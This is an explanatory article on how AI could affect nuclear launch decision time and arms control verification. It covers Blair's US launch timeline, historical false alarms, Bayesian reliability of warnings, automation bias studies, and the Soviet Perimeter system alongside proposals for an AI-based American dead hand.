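# How artificial intelligence affects nuclear decision time and the verification of arms control

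## How nuclear launch decisions are timed and how arms control is checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) could affect both the decision to launch nuclear weapons and the verification of arms control. Armed forces are adopting software that sorts satellite images, merges sensor readings and proposes options, which could give a leader facing an apparent attack more or less time to think. Similar software could count launchers or pick a weapons test out of a seismic record, helping states that have agreed to limit their weapons check whether the other side has complied. Most of the figures here are American because published accounts describe the American launch procedure far more fully than any other.

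### From detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers and links that carries warnings of an attack to a president and launch orders from the president to missile crews. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates of more than 200 separate systems in the American network, most of which also serve conventional forces. China has less Cold War hardware to replace than the United States does, and India and Pakistan put nuclear decisions under bodies led by their prime ministers.

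In the United States, the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes an emergency conference in which the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers assess the possible attack. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options. None of them can veto the president's decision.

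*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timeline. Bruce Blair was a Princeton researcher and a co-founder of Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons. His timeline begins when Russia fires an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Within a minute, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume and sends the data to early-warning crews, who judge whether an alert is real. By minute four, the crews must rate their confidence that North America is under threat as none, medium or high. If the rating is medium or high, officers spend the next five minutes notifying the president and dialling in whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to set out the threat, the options and the likely deaths in Russia, and to recommend a response.

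The president deliberates from about minute 10 to minute 17, chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code. The Pentagon war room turns the choice into a very short coded order and sends it by minute 20. Crews check the codes and unlock their missiles by minute 22, and the ICBMs leave their silos over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

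American practice requires two independent sources that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar, before anyone treats a warning as a real threat. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes this as one of the main checks on false alarms. But ground radars detect the missiles only in mid-flight, between minutes 10 and 15 on Blair's timeline, so the second confirmation arrives after the president has begun deliberating.

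Chambers and his co-authors, who wrote for the Pentagon at the request of Congress, also object to the idea that the decision process moves in a fixed sequence toward a launch. They describe the president and advisers going back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses. A launch is only one possible outcome, and the president can always decline to fire.

### The time budget

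The decision window is the number of minutes a leader has between a credible warning of attack and the last moment at which an order can take effect before impact. It is whatever the other steps leave over from the missile's flight:

decision window = flight time − detection − assessment − conference − execution

"Conference" here includes reaching the president and giving the briefing. "Execution" runs from the president's choice until the missiles have left their silos. For an ICBM, Blair's figures leave the president 27 − 1 − 3 − 6 − 10 = 7 minutes to choose, or 10 minutes if the flight takes the full half hour.

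According to Blair's 2018 article *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a missile fired from a submarine in a forward position arrives in about 15 minutes. The other steps take 20 minutes in the ICBM case, so the president would have no time to decide unless they were shortened. Blair writes that the briefing may last as little as 30 seconds and that the silo missiles could be launched within five minutes of the order. If the president also picks up the phone at once, the time left to decide is 15 − 1 − 3 − 0.5 − 5 = 5.5 minutes, close to the "six minutes or less" that Blair gives for high-threat situations.

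| Step (minutes, from Blair's figures) | ICBM from Russia | Submarine missile fired from close by |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 to 30 | 15 |
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 |
| Conference and briefing | 6 | 0.5 |
| Execution | 10 | 5 |
| Decision window | 7 to 10 | 5.5 |

The assumption about the phone is optimistic. If assembling the conference takes five minutes, as in the ICBM case, half a minute remains. Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korean and other missiles, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call.

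Submarine missiles could in principle arrive sooner still. Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* that a missile on a depressed trajectory, which is flatter than the usual high arc, would reach its target in about the time it takes to launch an ICBM. They noted that hitting hardened targets this way would require a manoeuvring warhead, which makes bombers and command posts more likely targets. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that Soviet submarines were unlikely to use this tactic. Still, planners worry about a fast strike on command posts, and Chambers and his co-authors rank an attack on the national leadership as the worst threat to decision time.

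The president's decision window in an ICBM attack seems to be a matter of minutes, but its exact length is uncertain. Published estimates for the same attack run from two minutes to twelve. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, leaves the president two or three minutes at best, while Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, cite a maximum of twelve. Much of the uncertainty is in the time needed to carry out a launch order. Brown and Lewis allow two minutes for launching ICBMs, and Blair's two accounts allow five and ten. A 1975 RAND report, among the declassified papers that the National Security Archive (2019) released, counted about seven minutes from the president's decision until a Minuteman missile reached high altitude. Part of the spread arises because these counts stop at different points. Using five minutes instead of ten in Blair's ICBM calculation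 lengthens the decision window from seven minutes to twelve. Chambers and his co-authors, who put operational details in a classified annex, refer publicly only to "a limited number of minutes".

Software cannot shorten a missile's flight time, and it could save little on detection, which already takes only a minute. Assessment and conference together take nine minutes in the ICBM case, and faster merging of sensor data or a clearer display for the president might recover some of them. But early-warning crews use the assessment minutes to recognise false alarms, as a Soviet officer did in 1983, so shortening the assessment could make it worse. The president also might not get the minutes saved, because commanders might come to expect a faster answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of specialists at which one panelist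 argued that delay itself can calm a crisis, because slow human channels leave time for restraint.

However, Chambers and his co-authors expect new weapons such as advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles to shorten warning time. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected, in which case leaders would have no time to decide before impact.

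### Why some states hurry and others can wait

These time limits apply only to a state that plans to fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land, a practice called launch on warning. A state with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, can wait and respond hours or days later.

Chambers and his co-authors write that a country faces pressure to fire early when part of its force is under threat, it cannot move that part to safety, and it can still launch it in time. Missiles in silos meet all three conditions. Bombers can take off if the warning comes early enough, and a submarine on patrol is hard to find. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start to fire between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed.

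The pressure also depends on the size of the attack. A counterforce strike targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. If it threatens a handful of silos, hundreds of other missiles remain and a president loses little by waiting. The dilemma is acute only if a massive strike looks likely to succeed, which Chambers and his co-authors consider extremely unlikely while submarines can hide.

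American administrations have long said that they do not rely on launch on warning, though they keep the option. Blair thought that the practice contradicted the policy. He described exercises in which officers press the president to authorise retaliation quickly, and quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, on a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* rejects such concerns, arguing that the missiles can leave within minutes of an order but are not about to be launched. The two sides agree on what the equipment can do but disagree about how a president would behave under that pressure. Past experience cannot settle this because, as Chambers and colleagues point out, warning staff caught every false alarm before a president had to decide whether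 to respond.

The argument for keeping the option to launch before an attack lands is that an attacker who expects to hit empty silos has less to gain from striking. Critics have proposed de-alerting, or physical changes that slow a launch, such as pinning open a missile's safety switch or storing warheads separately. Opponents answer that in a crisis both sides would rush to undo these changes, and each would be tempted to attack before the other had finished. Brown and Lewis suggest leaving the hardware unchanged and having the president instruct the military to plan and exercise for retaliation over days, which would allow more time to decide without creating a race to re-arm. This seems more practical, though like de-alerting it works only if enough of the force survives.

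China appears to be moving towards the faster pattern. Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, writes that Chinese satellites detect an ICBM in about 90 seconds and that an alert reaches a command centre in three to four minutes. Those figures nearly match the first two steps in Blair's sum. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that if China uses AI for early warning, optimism that the software can tell real alarms from false ones may weaken the habit of waiting for two kinds of sensor to agree.

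Strategic stability is the condition in which no side has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Hidden forces support it because a state that has them can safely wait. John Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI could undermine this stability by finding and tracking mobile launchers and submarines. A state that stopped trusting its submarines to stay hidden would again have to care about every minute of the decision window.

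### How states check an agreement

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state keeps an agreement. Treaties on long-range nuclear weapons have used four tools for this. To see how they work together, suppose two states agree to have no more than 400 missile launchers each.

Each state first declares its launchers, listing them by type and base. The list alone proves nothing, since a state that was cheating would submit one too, but it gives the other side a definite claim to test. A launcher at an unlisted site breaks the rules even if the state's total stays under 400.

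A state can use national technical means, its own satellites and other remote sensors, to check part of that claim without the other side's permission. Satellites can photograph silos, submarines in port and bombers on an airfield, but they cannot count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. Launchers that move or are kept under a roof are also hard to monitor.

The two states need on-site inspection for that. Inspectors pick a base from the list, arrive at short notice and compare what they find with what the host declared. If the treaty allows it, they can also choose one missile and count its warheads. Each inspection covers only one place on one day, so repeated inspections are more effective. If a state hid extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, a single random check would have a 90% chance of missing them, but ten independent checks would have only about a 35% chance of all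 missing them (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Inspections reveal little about undeclared sites.

Each side keeps its declaration current by sending notifications when something changes, for instance when a missile goes to a repair plant or a crew destroys a launcher. Without them, legitimate movements soon look like cheating, and inspectors no longer know what they should find. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026, but its inspections had stopped in March 2020, and its data exchanges and notifications had ended after Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. After that, each side relied mainly on its own national technical means.

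Much of verification consists of repeatedly comparing images and records with a list, which suits software. The Federation of American Scientists counts verification support among the lower-risk uses of AI in the nuclear field. A program can process satellite images faster than any analyst, but the images still don't show what is under a roof.

### Three kinds of AI

People use the word AI for programs that work, and go wrong, in quite different ways.

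Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as taking a set action when sensors report a certain reading. Engineers can read and test each rule, but problems arise when something happens that the rule-writers did not foresee. The Soviet Perimeter system, which could broadcast launch orders after an attack on the country's leadership, was semi-automatic and long predated modern machine learning.

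Developers train image and signal classifiers on many labelled pictures or recordings. The trained program gives each new one a score, for example for how closely it resembles a missile launcher or an underground explosion. Someone must choose the score at which the program raises an alert. Lowering this threshold catches more real cases but produces more false alarms. People cannot read the program's reasons directly, as they could with written rules, and it may fail on objects or conditions that were missing from its examples. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, uses this kind of computer vision.

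A language model is an AI system that learns from text, answers questions and reasons in words. An officer could use one to condense intelligence reports or draft options. This is a form of decision support, in which software sorts information or proposes options while a person decides. A language model's errors are harder to spot than errors in a classifier's score because they are written in fluent prose. In September 2025 Shanahan judged such models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. Models have improved fast since then, so his criticism of their brittleness may become outdated sooner than his criticism of their opacity. He also worried about AI agents, systems that take actions across networks with little supervision.

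His more immediate concern is how language models might come to influence nuclear decisions indirectly. An analyst outside NC3 could use one for routine work, and the text could pass unlabeled into a wider assessment that a president's advisers later rely on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would then affect people who do not know that a machine was involved. Several governments have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but those pledges do not settle what happens this early in the process.

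## False alarms and AI in missile early warning

The staff who judge missile warnings are busy even in peacetime. After a run of false alarms, two American senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), published a count of the alerts in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. They called four threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but never reached the last step, a conference that includes the president.

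Better software could probably reject many false alarms sooner. Whether it would have helped with the most serious ones depends on what caused each one.

### The best-known false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, set off the highest alarm level at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack. The system indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar was receiving echoes from the rising moon. The Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records that officers doubted the alarm because the computers had not predicted where any missile would land. Time's *Television Actuals* adds that the computers showed no launch point either. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also visiting New York. Wright notes that some accounts describe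 a calm check and others a sense of panic, and it is unclear how many minutes the decision took.

Engineers stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Then electrical interference from vehicles near the radar caused false alarms, and after that satellites and their debris did too. Engineers fixed each problem only after it appeared.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Test software that simulated an attack had fed data to the live display. Months of testing did not reproduce the fault, and NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), could not say whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

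Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and silo missiles, saw that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. The officers could check the display against the sensors because some sensors sent data directly to their command posts instead of through NORAD's computers. Brown wrote that they dismissed the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes after the test data appeared to assess that no attack was under way.

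Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during the alarm, but the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event, though he also had reason to reassure the president.

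The other major American case began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's screens showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Brown's memo to Carter, the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), gives the sequence. In less than two minutes, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screens showed missiles too, and later 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. The cause was a faulty chip, which put 2s in place of zeros in a message that NORAD sent continuously to test its lines.

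Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure for a threat assessment conference was already under way. On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. That alert ended after 17 minutes.

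On one of these nights, the warning nearly reached the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, on a call that woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brzezinski's military assistant reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, the assistant called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 1980.

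On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American ICBMs. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, writes that it had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not report an attack because he thought it unlikely that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. In a 1999 interview with the *Washington Post*, he said he decided after about five minutes. According to a summary by the Russian outlet RTVI, the political scientist Nathan Orlando argues that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported an attack. This is hard to establish because they never had to make that choice.

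On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews correctly detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear command terminal came on. Tracking then showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Accounts differ on how long this took, but the rocket came down about 24 minutes after launch.

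American officers had faced a similar problem in March 1980, when the Soviet Union test-fired submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands. One missile's possible flight path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the officers' threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once they knew that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

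In the American cases of 1979 and 1980, officers rejected the alarms mainly by comparing them with data that had reached them by another route. Petrov relied more on his idea of what an American attack would look like. His reasoning was sound in 1983, but it would fail against an attacker who opened with a few missiles aimed at command posts.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, since people had caught the machine's errors. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same errors could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The record can't settle this because it contains only a few serious cases, and people reached the right answer in all of them.

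### What a better classifier could change

A classifier trained to tell missiles from other things would affect the steps in Blair's timeline differently.

AI would save little time on detection. Satellites were already matching infrared readings against those of earlier Soviet missiles in 1980. A modern classifier might do this more accurately and so send staff fewer false alarms caused by fires, reflections and similar events.

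AI has more room to help with assessment. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Agahi also suggests using AI to spot unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. Such tools might make a comparison in seconds that takes a crew a minute or more. But they cannot make confirmation from ground radars arrive sooner, because those radars detect an ICBM only in mid-flight.

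A faster assessment would let the conference start sooner, though the president would still have to join the call. Fewer false alerts would also mean fewer needless conferences, but a better classifier would not affect execution.

A better missile classifier would probably have had mixed results in the historical cases. It might have recognised the sunlight in 1983 if its developers had trained it on similar images. It would have been little use in 1979, when test software was simulating a realistic attack, or in 1980, when the error arose after the sensor data had been analysed. A program that compared each display with the raw sensor data could have caught both errors, but officers made that comparison themselves in about a minute. In 1995 a classifier could have correctly reported a large rocket, but not Norway's purpose in launching it.

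### How likely an alert is to be real

Even an accurate system can produce alerts that are mostly false, because attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule shows how this works. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects an attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. Then:

chance that an alert is real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose, for illustration, that the daily chance of attack is 1 in 10,000, and that a hypothetical warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, there would be about 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alerts, or 9%, would be real.

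| Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

Reducing false alarms a hundredfold raises the probability that an alert is real from 9% to 91%. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change that probability. The strongest argument for using AI in early warning is therefore that a classifier that removes false alarms makes the remaining alerts much more informative. But a president who launched on such an alert would still have about a one in eleven chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

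The answer also depends heavily on *p*, which no sensor measures. A daily chance of 1 in 10,000 is about 3.6% a year, which may be far too high for peacetime. At 1 in 10 million, 99 out of 100 alerts are false even with the best classifier in the table. The last row shows the same system as the first row, but in a severe crisis in which leaders put the chance of attack that day at 1 in 100. An alert is then 91% likely to be real. Leaders would therefore have the most reason to believe an alarm when a mistake would be most dangerous, and their estimate of *p* could be wrong.

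There were four threat assessment conferences in the 547 days of the 1979–80 record, or one every 137 days. If the chance of attack had been 1 in 10,000 a day, each conference would have had roughly a 1% chance of concerning a real attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counts the alarm of 6 June 1980 as a fifth conference, which barely changes the result.

### Why the error rate is hard to know

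These calculations assume that the classifier's failure rate is known. Developers have enough recordings of missile tests to train it to recognize a single launch, but they have none of a large nuclear attack. Messmer adds that little data exists from nuclear crises, so a system trained on other crises may miss or misread the signals.

Testing is just as hard. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 100,000, an operator would need about 300,000 days without one, or more than 800 years. Engineers can replay old sensor data and simulate new events much faster than that. But a simulation includes only the disturbances its designers thought of, and nobody had anticipated the radar echoes from the moon that caused a false alarm in 1960. GAO, the American government's auditor, concluded after the 1980 alarms that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

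A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose that two sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and that staff act only when both give an alarm. If the errors are independent, both sensors will give false alarms together on one day in a million, and a joint alert will be about 99% likely to be real at the higher peacetime risk in the table. But if one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also sets off the second, that probability falls to about 50%.

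A fault in shared equipment can cause false alarms. In 1980, a faulty processor at NORAD sent bad data to several command posts, and direct sensor feeds helped to expose the error. An AI system that merges satellite and radar data into a single score could become another shared point of failure. Officers who saw only the score would not see disagreements between sensors, which have helped earlier officers recognize false alarms.

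Deliberate deception is worse still, because an adversary who understood a classifier could look for the conditions in which it fails, or break into the network and alter its data. A low error rate in ordinary use is little evidence that the system would withstand this. The adversary might try to hide an attack from the system, or cause repeated false alarms so that staff learn to ignore them. Brown had the same worry about accidental alarms, and told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined to prevent repeated false alarms from causing a real one to be ignored.

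### Whether people would still check

Automation bias affects the value of keeping a person in the process. Laboratory experiments have measured it in tasks simpler than missile warning. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched gauges in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

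In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military identification task in which they judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer, which showed how much weight they gave to each. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. The results also depended on the task's difficulty, people's self-confidence and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

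Neither experiment tested early-warning officers, who have long training and far more at stake. The students' results show that people may not use correct information even when it is on the next screen. The nine-country results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make an operator too trusting, so training would need to go further and include practice with the system's errors. Messmer also points to real military failures in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft with human operators involved.

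The officers of 1979 and 1980 showed little automation bias, but they were used to false alerts. The 147 conferences on possible threats averaged about two a week. Petrov distrusted his equipment because it was new. A classifier that removed nearly all false alarms would give officers less practice at rejecting them and more reason to trust the few that remained. Those few might also be the strangest, since the software would already have removed the familiar kinds. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists both misplaced trust and the loss of skills among the risks. Regular drills with realistic false alarms might preserve some of the skill, provided that test data did not reach the live system again.

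### Where the saved minutes would go

Supporters of AI in early warning, including Higgins (2025) in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argue that faster analysis would give leaders more time to think. Messmer adds that leaders could use the time to de-escalate. If software cut assessment from three minutes to one and nothing else changed, the decision window would grow from seven minutes to nine in Blair's ICBM case, and from 5.5 minutes to 7.5 in the case of a submarine firing from close by. Two more minutes would be a substantial gain for a president with so little time.

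Earlier assessments may not give leaders more time to decide, because people may change how they respond to them. Higgins himself warns that states might rush to automate and respond faster. Commanders might expect a faster answer, and a government that believes its rival can react in less time may speed up its own procedures. McDonnell and colleagues list shorter decision time as a risk of AI and longer decision time as a benefit. Both are possible because the software affects only when an assessment is ready, while military procedures and the people following them determine what happens next.

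Past changes have both strengthened and weakened the checking of attack warnings. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data coming directly from the sensors. This took time, which put bombers that needed to escape quickly at some risk. According to the National Security Archive, Blair argued that the safeguard of confirming an attack before responding grew weaker once war plans included an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s.

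If leaders came to accept a highly confident satellite classification without waiting for radar, they could treat a warning as confirmed up to about ten minutes earlier. This option is tempting because it would save much more time than faster assessment could, but it would remove the independent check that exposed the false attack in 1979. Higgins recommends that decision-makers always be able to compare AI conclusions with other sources, and suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. Using several algorithms would help against flaws in the training, but they could still make the same mistake if they all relied on the same satellite. Requiring radar confirmation, however confident the software is, would protect better against such shared mistakes, though it would leave less time in a real attack.

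## Automated retaliation, from the Soviet Perimeter system to AI-backed threats

A leader may fire on an unconfirmed warning out of fear that nobody will be left to give the order later. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to remove that fear. It could send launch orders to the missile forces after an attack had killed the country's leaders. It used fixed rules and simple sensors, but it is the closest known case of a state automating nuclear retaliation. Two American writers have since called for an AI version, and two political scientists have tested whether automation could also make nuclear blackmail more believable.

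### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the leadership could change that. If early warning reported an attack, the political and military leaders would confer and could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for transmitting a launch order but did not launch any missiles. The leaders would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate.

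The preliminary command also allowed at least one reserve command post to order a launch if the leaders no longer could. Podvig's account fits together with the one that Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) give in *Delegating Destruction* roughly as follows:

1. The leaders activate the system during a crisis or after a warning.
2. Sensors for radiation, ground shocks and air pressure look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
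3. If they register one, the system checks whether communications with the leadership still work.
4. If the link is dead, launch authority passes to officers in a protected bunker.
5. The bunker's order goes to special command rockets, which broadcast it directly to the missile silos and bypass every commander in between.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) identified the launches as an exercise of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. The General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at a test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an ICBM in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka.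 The exercise showed that the relay worked, but not how well the system's sensors would recognise a real attack. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

### How automatic it was

Blair described a nearly automatic system in which electronic devices detected the broken link and the nearby explosions, then assembled and transmitted a launch order with its unlock codes. In his account, a small team was there only to carry out mechanical procedures. A RAND paper on accidental nuclear war likewise describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight from national leaders.

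Podvig, more cautiously, writes that it is unknown how much freedom the bunker's operators had. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would switch on when tension was high and announce to the adversary. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way.

His account is better supported on this point because it rests on documents from the time. But those documents show what the leaders approved, and Blair may have been describing what the equipment could do. In both accounts, people were in the bunker, but it is unclear whether they could refuse to launch. An officer who must follow a checklist is a much weaker safeguard than one who is allowed to ask whether the explosion was an accident.

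Perimeter's current status is even less certain. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was modernising the system and keeping it on constant alert. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, which drew on a 2009 interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, reported that it was still in place but on lower alert. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form. Podvig thinks the basic way Russia commands its nuclear forces has probably not changed since Soviet times, although its published doctrine now mentions reliable data on a missile launch as a possible ground for nuclear use.

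### How it could give leaders more time

Perimeter could lengthen the decision window because only its activation, not the order to retaliate, had to take effect before impact. Activating a system like Perimeter needs no missile crews, so if the signal takes almost no time, leaders can use the minutes otherwise needed for execution to decide. By Blair's timings for the United States, the window would grow from 7 minutes to 17 in an ICBM attack, and from 5.5 to 10.5 for a submarine missile fired from close by. Soviet leaders would have had less time than this because they had no radars far enough forward to detect missiles early.

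The larger benefit is that a mistake would do less harm. If Soviet leaders had activated Perimeter during the false alarm of 1983 that Petrov rejected, the system should have launched nothing, because no explosions would have followed. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, called it insurance against hasty decisions based on unverified information, according to The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*. Thompson similarly concluded that the Soviets built the system partly "to deter themselves", as quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009).

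Thompson interviewed Yarynich at length, so these two statements are not independent, and Yarynich had some reason to present his own work favourably. But the argument is consistent with the Soviet strategy that Podvig describes. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners rejected launch on warning as their main option and chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate. According to an estimate in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who believed such estimates could wait before launching, provided that somebody could still send the order after an attack.

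Perimeter also created a new way for a war to start by mistake. The RAND paper treats a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war. The system required both an explosion and a lost link to the leadership, but one event could satisfy both conditions. A single accidental explosion near Moscow might trigger the sensors and cut communications at the same time. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have let a lone explosion pass without retaliating, assuming it was an accident. Officers cut off in a bunker would find that judgment much harder to make, and a fully automatic system would hold back only if its designers had written a rule for that case.

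A state can also get the extra time without automation. Blair pointed out that American presidents had given military commanders the authority to order retaliation in similar circumstances, when they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He dated these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s. They carry a different risk, that an officer might misuse the authority, but a person still has to decide.

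### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own dead hand, and they repeated the argument in a second article. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises their reasoning: hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike, which might therefore cripple nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) before a president could order retaliation. An adversary who believed this would have less reason to hold back, so the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to maintain deterrence.

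Lowther and McGiffin describe a real problem. Chambers and his co-authors also worried about a sudden strike on the leadership, and critics object mainly to the proposed remedy. Schwartz and Horowitz report that almost all scholars see substantial risk in removing people from decisions on nuclear use. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argue that AI can strengthen nuclear stability in other ways, still insist on a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons.

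Several of the objections concern how an automated system could fail. It could make the kind of error that people caught in past false alarms, too fast for anyone to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could reverse a nuclear launch. The system might also rely on skewed data. Soviet analysts fed selected evidence into a computer program called VRYAN. The evidence tended to confirm their fear of an American first strike, and the program's biased results contributed to the Soviet war scare of 1983.

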